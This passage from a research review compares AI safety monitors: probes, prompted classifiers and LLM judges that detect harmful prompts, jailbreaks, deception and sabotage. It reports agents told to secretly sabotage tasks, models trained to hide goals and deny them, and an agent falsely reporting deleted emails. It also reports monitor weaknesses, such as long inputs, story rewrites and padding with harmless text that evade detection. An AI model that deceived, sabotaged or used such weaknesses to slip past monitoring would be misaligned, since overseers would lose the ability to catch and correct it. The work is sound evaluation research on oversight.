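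They trained on 3,175 examples, almost all of them short, and used a separate validation set to choose thresholds and compare training runs. The test set added very long prompts, known jailbreaks and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Even the ordinary harmless prompts differed, with none about coding in the validation set and all about coding in the test set. No prompt appeared in more than one of the three sets.

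The table gives error rates in percent. The three Gemini models received a written instruction to classify each prompt and no special training.

| Monitor | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Story attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
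| Attention probe | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 |
| Rolling attention probe | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.2 | 11.4 | 55.4 | 27.4 | 10.6 | 41.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 20.9 | 10.6 | 33.9 |

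All three probes were trained only on short inputs. The mean linear probe and the attention probe caught short attacks reasonably well but missed most long ones, while the rolling attention probe missed only 3.0% of long attacks. The miss rates are consistent with a test of 231 long attacks, of which the attention probe missed 203 and the rolling attention probe missed 7.

### Why the redesigned probe works

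The long prompts were mostly computer code, and the harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens. A mean linear probe averages over all tokens, so a 50-token request in a prompt of that length contributes about 1/18,000 of the average.

An attention probe tries to give important tokens more weight. A small neural network first converts the activations at token *j* into a shorter list, *y*ⱼ. The probe then uses two learned lists of weights, *q* and *v*, to compute

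score = Σⱼ exp(*q*·*y*ⱼ)(*v*·*y*ⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*y*ⱼ).

Here *v*·*y*ⱼ measures how harmful a token looks, and exp(*q*·*y*ⱼ) is the weight it receives. Suppose a prompt contains 50 harmful tokens, each with 148 times the weight of a harmless one. Together they receive 89% of the total weight if the prompt has 1,000 tokens, but less than 1% if it has 900,000, because there are so many more harmless tokens.

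The rolling version computes the same weighted average over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest result:

score = max over *t* of [Σ exp(*q*·*y*ⱼ)(*v*·*y*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*q*·*y*ⱼ)], with both sums running from *j* = *t* − 9 to *t*.

Text elsewhere in the prompt can no longer dilute a harmful passage. (The formulas describe one attention "head", and the probe uses ten, each with its own *q* and *v*.)

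Taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, because every extra group of tokens is another chance to trigger one. If each group had an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering a false alarm, a harmless prompt with 900,000 groups would be flagged 59% of the time. One probe that Kramár and colleagues tried, which took the maximum over single tokens, flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. The rolling probe largely avoided this problem.

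Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked slightly better than changing the architecture, missing 1.3% of long attacks. But it was 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory.

The rolling attention probe missed fewer multi-turn attacks than the ordinary one, but about the same share of known jailbreaks and story attacks. The redesign solved a problem the researchers had already identified, but there is little sign that it helped with attacks whose wording was unfamiliar.

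The comparison with linear probes may also be too favourable to the new designs. On a group of public datasets, Kramár and colleagues' linear probes had a median AUROC of 0.81, while standard logistic regression, also a linear method, reached 0.94. They suspect that their training settings suited larger probes. Better training might improve the linear probe's results on short prompts, but a plain average would still dilute the signal in long ones.

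### Does validation identify the best probe?

The Gemini results include no accuracy on data like the training set, so they can't be used to fit a baseline. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) provide a better test in *Beyond Linear Probes*. They trained five kinds of probe on each of four language models using WildGuardMix, a large set of harmful and harmless prompts. The probes' F1 scores (multiplied by 100) were 95 to 98 on examples held back from the training set, but 83 to 89 on the benchmark's separate test set.

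Across these twenty probes, the correlation between the two scores is 0.79, by this reference's calculation. Validation scores can therefore be informative even when they are all high. However, much of the correlation comes from differences between the four watched models, and probes on the same model are not independent cases.

Probe architecture made little difference here. The most elaborate design, which adds terms for combinations of activations to a linear probe, raised the test score from 88.0 to 88.9 on Gemma 3 27B. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, it raised the validation score by 1.9 points but the test score by less than 0.1.

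Validation was less useful for choosing between training runs of the same probe. Kramár and colleagues trained each architecture from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. This reduced test error by a median of only 0.3 percentage points compared with a typical run, while moving from the mean linear probe to the best architecture reduced it by 3.9 points. For one design, the selected run had an error of 8.6%, slightly worse than the typical run's 8.4% and well above the 4.7% of the best run.

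A change in training that improves a probe on familiar data can make it worse on unfamiliar data. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained spam-detection probes on emails and tested them on both emails and text messages. With 50 to 150 spam examples, training on many more ordinary emails than spam, rather than equal numbers of each, raised average recall at 1% false positives by 1.5 points on emails but lowered it by 5.9 points on text messages.

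### Prompted models and cascades

The Gemini classifiers were not consistently better than probes, even though they did not have to learn from a narrow training set. Compared with the rolling probe, Flash missed half as many story attacks but more than three times as many known jailbreaks. Pro, the more capable model, missed more attacks of every kind than Flash, partly because it raised fewer false alarms. Flash-Lite missed over half the long attacks. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other instructions, but none reduced both misses and false alarms.

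Whether Flash or the rolling probe has the lower error depends on how heavily each type of mistake is weighted. The researchers first calculated a weighted error that counted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Flash had an error of 2.0% and the probe 2.6%. When they cut the weight on missed attacks to a fifth of its previous value and reset the probe's threshold, the probe had the lower error, at 0.9% compared with 1.3% for Flash. The probe then missed 70% of story attacks.

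A cascade can combine the probe with an LLM. The probe passes prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one and sends the rest to the LLM. With Flash as the LLM, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. (The published figures for the share of prompts sent to Flash range from about 3% to 8%.) The uncertainty ranges overlap for most settings, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

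McKenzie and colleagues found that a cascade could outperform its probe even when the LLM was weaker than the probe, which suggests that the two make different mistakes. But the LLM can only correct the cases it receives. If averaging gives a long attack the same low score as harmless code, the probe will confidently pass it and the LLM will never check it. The cascade can still catch an unfamiliar attack that the probe misclassifies, but only if the probe's score is uncertain enough for the attack to be sent to the LLM.

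## Do probes generalise better on larger models and with more training data?

Probes have generalised better with more training data and, less consistently, on larger models. Most of the direct evidence for both comes from one set of experiments on AI agents that sabotage their users' tasks. In these experiments, adding more examples of the same kinds kept raising AUROC, and probes on the smallest models did much worse than probes on medium-sized ones. Recall at a strict threshold stopped improving beyond about 27 billion parameters in one family of models, but kept rising up to 550 billion in another. The experiments include too few in-distribution scores to show whether more data or larger models add effective robustness.

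### Probes that read the answer to a question

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on up to 153,000 transcripts, compared with about 800 prompts in *False Sense of Security*. Their probes detect "knowing falsehoods", statements a model makes while believing they are false. They avoided guessing at a model's beliefs by training on transcripts that contain the evidence, such as one where an assistant misreports a tool's output. About three quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets, with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply added at the end.

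They compared four kinds of probe, each using activations from six layers:

- a linear probe for each layer, with the scores averaged
- a small neural network for each layer, with the scores averaged
- a covariance probe, which also uses the way activations vary together from token to token
- an "axial" probe, a small transformer that combines information across tokens and layers.

The axial probe has about 7 to 8 million adjustable numbers, compared with 12,000 to 49,000 for the six linear probes together.

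The main test used SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated office and household tasks. In one task, the agent has to repay friends after a holiday. In half the runs, its instructions also tell it to secretly send $5,000 to another account. After each step, the researchers inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". The probe should flag every step from the first act of sabotage onwards. The nine agents were five Qwen3.5 models, three Nemotron-3 models and Kimi K3. The best AUROC was 0.987.

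### More examples of the same kinds

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the effect of training data volume by training probes for the three largest models on subsets of 3,000 to 39,000 transcripts and on the full set. Each subset drew equally from all 28 families, whereas some families in the full set are more than five times as large as others. AUROC was still rising at the largest size. The table shows the gain from the last step, which increased the number of transcripts fourfold from 39,000 and also changed the balance between families.

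| Probe | Qwen3.5 397B | Nemotron-3 Ultra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | +0.003 | +0.004 | +0.007 |
| Small neural networks | +0.006 | +0.005 | +0.175 |
| Axial | +0.010 | +0.004 | +0.026 |
| Covariance | +0.007 | +0.0005 | +0.002 |

All twelve estimates are positive, and nine have a 95% interval that excludes zero. Most are small, partly because many of these probes already had high AUROCs. The largest, 0.175 for the neural networks on Kimi K3, may have more to do with training settings than with data. The researchers chose the settings on Qwen3.5 397B, and for that one probe the settings were clearly worse than the best alternative on Kimi K3.

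Probes with larger training sets also trained for longer. Each probe made one pass through its data in batches of 32, so the smallest set gave about 94 updates and the largest about 4,780. Repeating the smaller sets might therefore have produced some of the same gain. An experiment with the same number of updates at every size would separate the effect of more data from that of longer training.

### Larger watched models

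Almost every probe's AUROC improved with model size within the Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 families, and every probe scored far lower on the smallest model in each family. Recall at 1% false positives was more mixed for the largest models. The last column reports whichever of the four probes did best on the test, so it slightly overstates performance.

| Watched model | Parameters (billions) | Covariance probe | Axial probe | Best of four |
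|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 2 | 14.0% | 7.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 | 46.2% | 40.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | 27 | 74.7% | 73.2% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 122 | 70.6% | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | 397 | 73.0% | 50.3% | 73.0% |
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 30 | 3.2% | 9.0% | 23.2% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 120 | 32.9% | 38.6% | 38.6% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 550 | 29.1% | 29.9% | 45.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 64.5% | 61.2% | 64.5% |

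In the Qwen3.5 family, the best recall rose fivefold between 2 and 27 billion parameters and then stayed at 73–75%. In the Nemotron-3 family, it was still rising at the largest size. The axial probe did worse on the largest model in each family than on the second largest. The researchers chose the training settings using Qwen3.5 397B, so poor settings can't explain the drop on that model.

Each agent produced its own transcripts, so these comparisons change the test as well as the model. The smallest Qwen model attempted the sabotage in only 66 of 206 runs, while the largest attempted it in 349 of 350. The smallest also never completed its ordinary task in the gradable runs. More capable agents may also hide sabotage better, so the flat recall on the larger Qwen models could mean that the probes improved but the sabotage became harder to detect.

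Part of the improvement seems to come from how well the models understand the inserted question. Changing the question's wording moved a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on the 2-billion-parameter model, but by at most 0.06 on Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more.

A separate test kept each probe's threshold fixed, as an operator would have to. The threshold was set on honest training-style transcripts to allow 5% false positives. Models were given multiple-choice questions they could reliably answer, along with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and were then asked whether they would have given the same answer without the hint. On most of the larger models, the axial probe caught 53–97% of the lies and flagged no more than 7% of the honest answers. On Qwen3.5 2B and Nemotron-3 Nano, the axial and covariance probes flagged 20–97% of the honest answers. Avoiding the smallest models therefore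 also made thresholds more reliable, at least for the axial probe.

### Do familiar scores predict these results?

Hollinsworth and colleagues report in-distribution AUROC only for the three largest models, from the runs they used to choose training settings, so we can't fit a baseline across model sizes or amounts of data. We can still use the scores to roughly compare the four kinds of probe on two models.

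| Watched model | Probe | AUROC, familiar data | Recall on SHADE-Arena, 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | Linear | 0.969 | 45.6% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | Small neural networks | 0.982 | 39.2% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | Covariance | 0.998 | 29.1% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | Axial | 0.999 | 29.9% |
| Kimi K3 | Linear | 0.923 | 16.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Small neural networks | 0.917 | 30.5% |
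| Kimi K3 | Covariance | 0.999 | 64.5% |
| Kimi K3 | Axial | 0.999 | 61.2% |

On Kimi K3, the probes that scored best on familiar data also caught the most sabotage, but on Nemotron-3 Ultra the ranking was almost exactly reversed. The familiar-data scores for the linear probes and neural networks are averages over single layers, so the probes that combine layers would probably score higher. Even so, a developer who chose the Nemotron-3 Ultra probe with the best score on familiar data would have missed about 70% of the sabotage steps, while the simplest probe missed 54%.

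The evidence that larger probes do better is mixed. The axial and covariance probes were clearly better on Kimi K3 and on the questions with misleading hints, but not on Nemotron-3 Ultra's sabotage.

### Limits of the sabotage tests

Hidden instructions told the agents to commit sabotage, and those instructions were still in the context when the probe read the model's activations. A detector that recognised only the presence of a hidden instruction would score every sabotage step above every step from an honest run, but no higher than the harmless steps before the sabotage began. On Qwen3.5 397B, this would give an AUROC of about 0.83, because about a third of the harmless steps come from runs with a hidden instruction. 0.83 is therefore a better baseline than 0.5 for judging the best probes.

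The hidden instruction also gave probes an advantage over Hollinsworth and colleagues' text monitors, which were language models that were not given that instruction. The best probe for Qwen3.5 397B caught at least 25 percentage points more sabotage steps than Kimi K3 did as a text monitor.

The SHADE-Arena thresholds came from the test episodes, so the recall figures assume that the operator already knows how harmless steps will score. The researchers also changed the inserted question for BashArena, a set of system administration tasks with longer runs. There they asked directly about "a hidden side task", because the vaguer question produced more false positives. An operator who doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect may have to use the vaguer question.

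Other models wrote nearly all of the training transcripts, and few of the transcripts include reasoning. This makes the results on agents more impressive as generalisation, but it is unclear how the probes would perform on ordinary traffic.

### Lie detectors on 31 models

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared detectors on a wider range of models, covering 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The models answered trivia questions under instructions encouraging them either to be honest or to lie. The researchers used only questions that a model could answer correctly under neutral instructions.

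Two of the four detectors were probes. The Apollo probe averaged its scores over the tokens of the answer, and the Did-You-Lie probe read the model's yes-or-no reply to a question about whether it had lied. The other two were a language model that read the reasoning and a classifier based on the probabilities of answers to unrelated questions.

All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlation between a detector's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) and the model's score on a general capability index was between 0.41 and 0.71. Capability is different from size, though, and detectors often did better on newer small models than on older large ones. For example, the Apollo probe scored 0.89 on Qwen3.5 4B and 0.74 on Qwen3 32B.

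We can compare the two using the 20 models that have both a capability score and a parameter count in their names.

| Probe | Rank correlation with capability | Rank correlation with number of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.58 | 0.24 |

With only 20 models, the correlations with size could be due to chance. Trends within families are also inconsistent. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 4 models, the Apollo probe's score rose from 0.79 to 0.95, while the Did-You-Lie probe's fell from 0.76 to 0.68. Improvements in training may therefore help probes as much as additional parameters do, which would help explain why *False Sense of Security* found no benefit from size within older families.

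### Hidden goals

The same detectors did much worse on lies that models had learned through training. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to pursue a hidden goal and deny it when asked. For instance, one version deliberately gets maths questions wrong in English, and another assumes the user is a woman. They kept only denials in which the model's private reasoning showed it knew about the goal.

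| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, hidden goals | AUROC, hidden goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was close to chance, but its AUROC was not, so part of the failure came from a threshold that did not suit the new data.

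Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested their own probes on seven of these models. The axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. They traced part of the difference to the probe's design. A linear probe on a single layer, like the simpler designs that Cooney and colleagues considered, had a median between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. At the best layer, this was still about 0.11 higher than the Did-You-Lie probe. The larger training set could explain anywhere from none to most of that gain, because the choice of questions or other differences in the tests could also have contributed.

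The 0.94 also depends on access to the reasoning, which mentioned the hidden goal in every lie kept for the test. A version of the test without the reasoning, but with an eighth model added, gave a median AUROC of 0.91. Asking the model whether it had been truthful and comparing the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" did just as well. At 2% false positives, the axial probe caught a median of 40% of the lies, ranging from 5% for the model that fails maths questions to 94% for one that secretly promotes a cloud computing company.

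Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the maths model may not believe it has a hidden goal when nobody has asked it a maths question. When they had it answer a maths question wrongly beforehand, the probe's AUROC on the model's later denials rose from 0.63 to 0.93. This fits their explanation, but the wrong answer also put evidence of the lie into the transcript, which made the transcript more like the probe's training data.

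Both studies of hidden goals used models with 27 billion parameters, and neither varied the amount of training data. They therefore provide no direct evidence that scale helps detect hidden goals.

### Which kinds of variety matter?

Using Qwen3.5 397B, Hollinsworth and colleagues also varied the number of families the training transcripts came from, between 1 and 28, while keeping the number of transcripts fixed. With 6,000 transcripts, using several families instead of one often raised AUROC, by up to about 0.05. With 39,000 transcripts, using 28 families instead of 14 changed average AUROC by no more than 0.005.

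This seems to conflict with the results for guardrail classifiers, where new kinds of failure helped more than size. The makeup of the families in *Telling FIBS* may explain the difference. Every family is half honest and half deceptive, and most pair an honest or dishonest answer with a true or false reply to a question about it, so even one family can teach a probe to separate a false reply from other features of the conversation.

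*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a simple game in which a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should tell the truth to an ally and the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so a probe trained only on allies could learn either one and still score 100% on more conversations with allies. Testing the probe on conversations with rivals shows which one it learned, because the two possibilities lead to opposite scores.

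Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for detecting the true bit in conversations with rivals. This ranking is almost perfectly backwards, so the information was still there. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000. The mixed training set was about twice as large, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. But more conversations with allies could not have helped a probe separate the true bit from the bit the model stated, because the two are the same in all of them.

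Another experiment shows unusually clearly that a probe's accuracy on familiar conversations can fail to predict its performance on unfamiliar ones. Two probes on Llama 3.1 8B, trained under different instructions, both correctly classified every held-out conversation with allies. On conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080.

Probes trained only on allies also scored close to zero on a larger model, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. However, the game's prompt contains the secret bit, so a probe may only need to find a copy of it. Detecting a lie about something the model had to work out could be harder.

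Even more varied training data does not always help. Cooney and colleagues retrained the Apollo probe on a more varied set of honest and deceptive examples. Its performance improved on 10 models and worsened on 19, and median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Varying the writing style may help more with some failures. Jayabahu cites Kumar (2026), who attributed poor transfer to narrow training data and fixed it by adding examples in other styles.

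### Recall when false alarms must be rare

Deception probes can have high AUROCs but low recall, as the harmful-request probes in the previous section did. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave agents everyday tasks under pressures such as a limit on searches or a conflicting order from a manager. A language model then checked what each agent told the user against the record of the agent's actions. One agent had deleted no emails but reported deleting all the eligible ones.

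Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes on GLM-4.7-Flash as it read the transcripts of other agents. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on runs by Gemini agents. With a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless turns, it caught only 7 of the 37 runs with false claims, or 19% (95% Wilson interval 9–34%). It caught 57% when the threshold flagged 2% of harmless turns, and all of them at 5%. Most of the false claims therefore scored just below the strictest threshold. The study used only one model for the probes, so it did not test whether a larger one would do better.

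A 1% limit on false alarms per turn also allows a much higher rate per run. The agents took an average of 16 turns, so if false alarms were independent, about 15% of honest runs would raise at least one. Honest SHADE-Arena runs by Qwen3.5 397B averaged 31 steps, which would raise the figure to about 27%. To limit false alarms to 1% of runs, an operator would need a much stricter threshold for each step, and recall would be lower than the 73% in the table.

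## Are larger LLM judges reliable on outputs they were not validated on?

Existing evidence does not show that larger LLM judges are reliable on outputs they were not validated on. Four judges from 2024 did little better than guessing on one set of outputs from attacked models, partly because of how researchers selected the outputs. Newer and larger judges have agreed well with people in some unfamiliar settings, but they often apply their default definition of harm even when the instructions give a different one. None of the main studies compares judges that differ only in size, so they cannot show whether size adds effective robustness.

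### How researchers validate a judge

Researchers usually compare a judge's verdicts with human labels on a fixed set of outputs. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks and defences, used 200 jailbreak prompts with their responses and 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4 each agreed with the human labels more than 90% of the time. The HarmBench classifier, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned as a judge, wrongly flagged 26.8% of the harmless examples.

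*Chain of Risk* (2026) validated its LLM judges on only 80 examples and found that they agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. At that sample size, an observed agreement of 87% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 78% to 92%.

This kind of agreement is measured in-distribution, on outputs from particular models under particular attacks, labelled according to one set of rules. Other researchers then use the same judge on new attacks and newer models, often without collecting more labels.

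### Four judges on attacked models

*A Coin Flip for Safety* describes three ways the outputs an LLM judge scores can differ from those it was validated on. Attacks can produce garbled or unusual text (attack shift), each monitored model writes in its own style (model shift), and some kinds of harm are harder to recognise than others (data shift).

To test all three, the researchers gave 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They made the requests directly, with repeated sampling, and through four attacks: GCG, best-of-N, PAIR (in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request) and a version of GCG that uses a judge's score to guide its search. People rated 6,642 outputs from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The judges were Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier.

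The main comparison used 2,746 of the outputs, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for every combination of model and attack. Many accuracies were close to 50%. With direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs and 58% of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's. A better threshold would not have helped much, since JailJudge's AUROC on the Llama outputs ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across the attacks. Combining judges didn't solve the problem either, because for some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong.

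Accuracy also varied by request. It averaged 70% on the 41 easiest requests, compared with 57% or 53% on all 100 (the paper gives both figures). The researchers picked those 41 using the same accuracy results, so 70% probably overestimates accuracy on new outputs.

### How much of the failure comes from the selection?

People labelled only outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This saved a lot of work, because most attacks end in a refusal and best-of-N can make 10,000 attempts per request. But it also removed the easy negatives, which can lower a judge's measured accuracy. For example, if a judge is right on 98% of 800 plain refusals and 55% of 200 other outputs, its accuracy is 89% on all 1,000 outputs but 55% once the refusals are filtered out.

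The filter also made the remaining harmless outputs unusually hard to classify, since StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged every one of them. StrongREJECT would score exactly 50% on the balanced set, however accurate it is in general, because it flagged every output in the set. Judges that make similar mistakes will also score close to 50%. ImageNet-A was likewise built from one classifier's mistakes, so it is unusually hard for that classifier and for others that make similar mistakes.

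Selection probably doesn't explain the whole result. Suppose two judges' scores follow normal curves, harmful outputs score 2.5 standard deviations higher on average, and the judges' scores correlate at 0.8 within each class. If the first judge flags 2% of harmless outputs, the second judge's AUROC falls from 0.96 on all outputs to about 0.83 on the flagged ones, which is still well above the figures for JailJudge.

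Other studies suggest that these judges are far better than chance on a less selective sample. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) found that the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 88.3% of 400 responses, which included refusals. In two comparisons reported by *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), the same classifier agreed with people 82% and 90% of the time. Wang and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.90 for Llama Guard.

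Judges can still do better than chance when the test set contains no refusals. Mu also tested six judges on 330 responses from *JailMeter* (2026), none of which were refusals. One of the weaker judges, the prompt from *JailbreakBench*, caught 75% of the successful attacks and wrongly flagged 12% of the failed ones. The near-chance accuracies therefore seem specific to outputs that another judge had flagged.

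Those outputs matter to researchers who count successful attacks. Even with a 1% false-positive rate, a judge would wrongly count about 100 of 10,000 harmless best-of-N responses as successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplied reported success rates by the judge's precision, and best-of-N went from the most successful attack to the least successful in one comparison. This correction makes sense if an attack stops at the first flagged output, but it understates success if the attack collects several. If an attack collects ten flagged outputs, and each independently has a 20% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 89%.

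The published summary of the labels also contains an error. It lists 1,437 outputs as harmful (78%) and 5,205 as harmless (22%), but 1,437 is 22% of the total. The percentages are probably swapped, because the number of outputs falls as the harm rating rises. If so, nearly four out of five of StrongREJECT's flags in this sample were false alarms.

All four judges date from 2024, and the study did not include a large general-purpose model as a judge. It provides good evidence that researchers should not trust small judges' counts of successful attacks without checking them, but little evidence about the effect of scale.

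### A change of style and a test for a line

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for the same judges on original and altered outputs, which allows a small line test. The researchers had a language model rewrite 100 responses from the *JailbreakBench* validation set, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news or stories. A human annotator gave the rewritten versions almost exactly the same labels as the originals. The researchers also added text designed to mislead the judge while leaving the harmful content in place.

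The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column is the correlation, on the probit scale, between the four judges' original and altered accuracies.

| Version of the responses | HarmBench | ShieldGemma 9B | Llama Guard 3 8B | WildGuard | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83 | 70 | 92 | 93 | |
| Bullet points | 85 | 71 | 93 | 94 | 1.00 |
| News | 78 | 70 | 90 | 94 | 0.97 |
| Story | 75 | 63 | 90 | 91 | 0.99 |
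| Instruction to answer "safe" | 87 | 71 | 91 | 93 | 0.98 |
| Long harmless answer added at the end | 84 | 82 | 93 | 50 | −0.23 |
| Harmless answers added before and after | 86 | 54 | 84 | 50 | 0.15 |

A judge's accuracy on the original responses predicted its accuracy on the rewrites well when only the style changed. There were only four judges, so this mostly means that ShieldGemma stayed the weakest and the two best stayed ahead. All versions came from the same 100 responses, so a judge that scored well by chance on the originals would probably score well on the rewrites too.

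The relationship disappeared when harmless answers surrounded the harmful one. WildGuard, which had the best original accuracy, labelled every response safe in this setting. The HarmBench classifier did better, but it missed 94% of the harmful responses when the harmless answer at the end was long enough.

Accuracy understates the effect of the story style. The HarmBench classifier's false-negative rate rose from 12% to 36%, the largest increase for any style, while its false-positive rate fell from 22% to 14%. If its scores for harmful and harmless responses are normally distributed with equal variance, the distance between their means shrank from 1.95 to 1.44 standard deviations, so a new threshold would recover only part of the loss. ShieldGemma's false-negative rate rose from 50% to 70%, but by the same calculation the distance only fell from 1.28 to 1.23, so its problem was mainly the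 threshold.

### New information and new definitions of harm

A judge also has to handle changes in its instructions. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested 13 judges with new background information and new definitions of safety. Ten were general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and three were built for safety. Those with published sizes range from 3 to 235 billion parameters.

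To test whether background information helps the judges, people wrote 194 prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024, when the training data for many of the judges ends. In one, "learn Chinese" is sports slang suggesting that a player is bad enough to end up playing in China. Explaining the slang or event raised the judges' F1 scores by 0.06 on average, while irrelevant explanations had little effect. In a second set of prompts, in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explaining local terms did not consistently help, probably because most judges could already interpret the terms.

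Most of the judges' verdicts stayed the same in both tests, which is not necessarily a fault. An explanation should change a verdict only if it adds information the judge lacked, and verdicts did change more often on prompts with rare words. A judge's size did not predict whether it benefited from the explanations. GPT-OSS, with 20 billion parameters, gained 0.09, while Qwen3, with 235 billion, did slightly worse.

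The results for new definitions are more worrying. One definition counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sex as unsafe. Another counted even neutral information on a listed topic as unsafe. On the multilingual prompts, judges needed to change over 15% of their verdicts to follow these definitions, but they changed only about 5%. Removing the usual definition made almost no difference to accuracy, which suggests that judges had been relying on a similar definition learned in training.

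Most of the judges could follow an unusual rule when the texts were harmless, scoring above 95% on texts about sports and other harmless subjects when told that only ball sports were unsafe. When Alloula and colleagues replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed all mention of safety, judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often in response to the new definitions. Average balanced accuracy on the multilingual prompts under the self-harm definition rose from 57.5% to 68.1%. But neutral labels are not a dependable remedy, since they lowered accuracy on the prompts with responses from 68.4% to 49.4% under the stricter definition.

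In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) found judges much more responsive. They gave five judges 200 records of AI agents' actions, first with a strict policy and then with a lenient one. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed. The four smaller judges changed 398 verdicts and a larger one, GPT-5.6-sol, changed 118. All but one of these changes were in the expected direction.

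One study used a lenient policy, which changes the correct verdict only in borderline cases, while the other called all mentions of self-harm safe, which contradicts what the models learned in safety training. Weng and colleagues also deliberately included many borderline cases. If these made up half of the 200 records, as they did in the larger sample, about half of the verdicts should have changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 would then have changed too few (32%) and DeepSeek-V3.2 too many (71%), so a change in the right direction is not enough to show that a judge applied the new policy correctly.

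Weng and colleagues also reworded the policy without changing its meaning. Moving an exception clause to the beginning changed verdicts at a rate up to 9.1 percentage points higher than rerunning the same prompt did. GPT-5.6-sol's verdicts changed no more often after rewording than on a repeat run. Weng and colleagues still call it fragile because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear cases with equivalent wording, but those changes may be random variation rather than sensitivity to wording.

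Judges given the same instruction can also apply different definitions of safety. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, measured agreement among six judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. When the judges rated whether a response was safe, alpha was 0.60 for queries about violence and similar harms, but −0.04 for queries involving advice and automated decisions in areas such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most responses in the second group unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. The study has no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right. As with public guardrails, a larger model would not necessarily resolve such a disagreement.

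### What counts as familiar for a prompted judge?

A fine-tuned judge has a training set, so researchers can say which outputs are in-distribution. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges with 8 to 24 billion parameters to choose the correct answer from a pair. On competition maths problems, judges trained on answers from older, weaker models were less accurate on answers from newer, stronger ones, across all three base models and all three training methods. Retraining on the newer answers helped, and the retrained judges could still assess older answers fairly well. The study did not test safety judgments, but a safety judge faces the same shift whenever it is used on models newer than those it was trained to assess.

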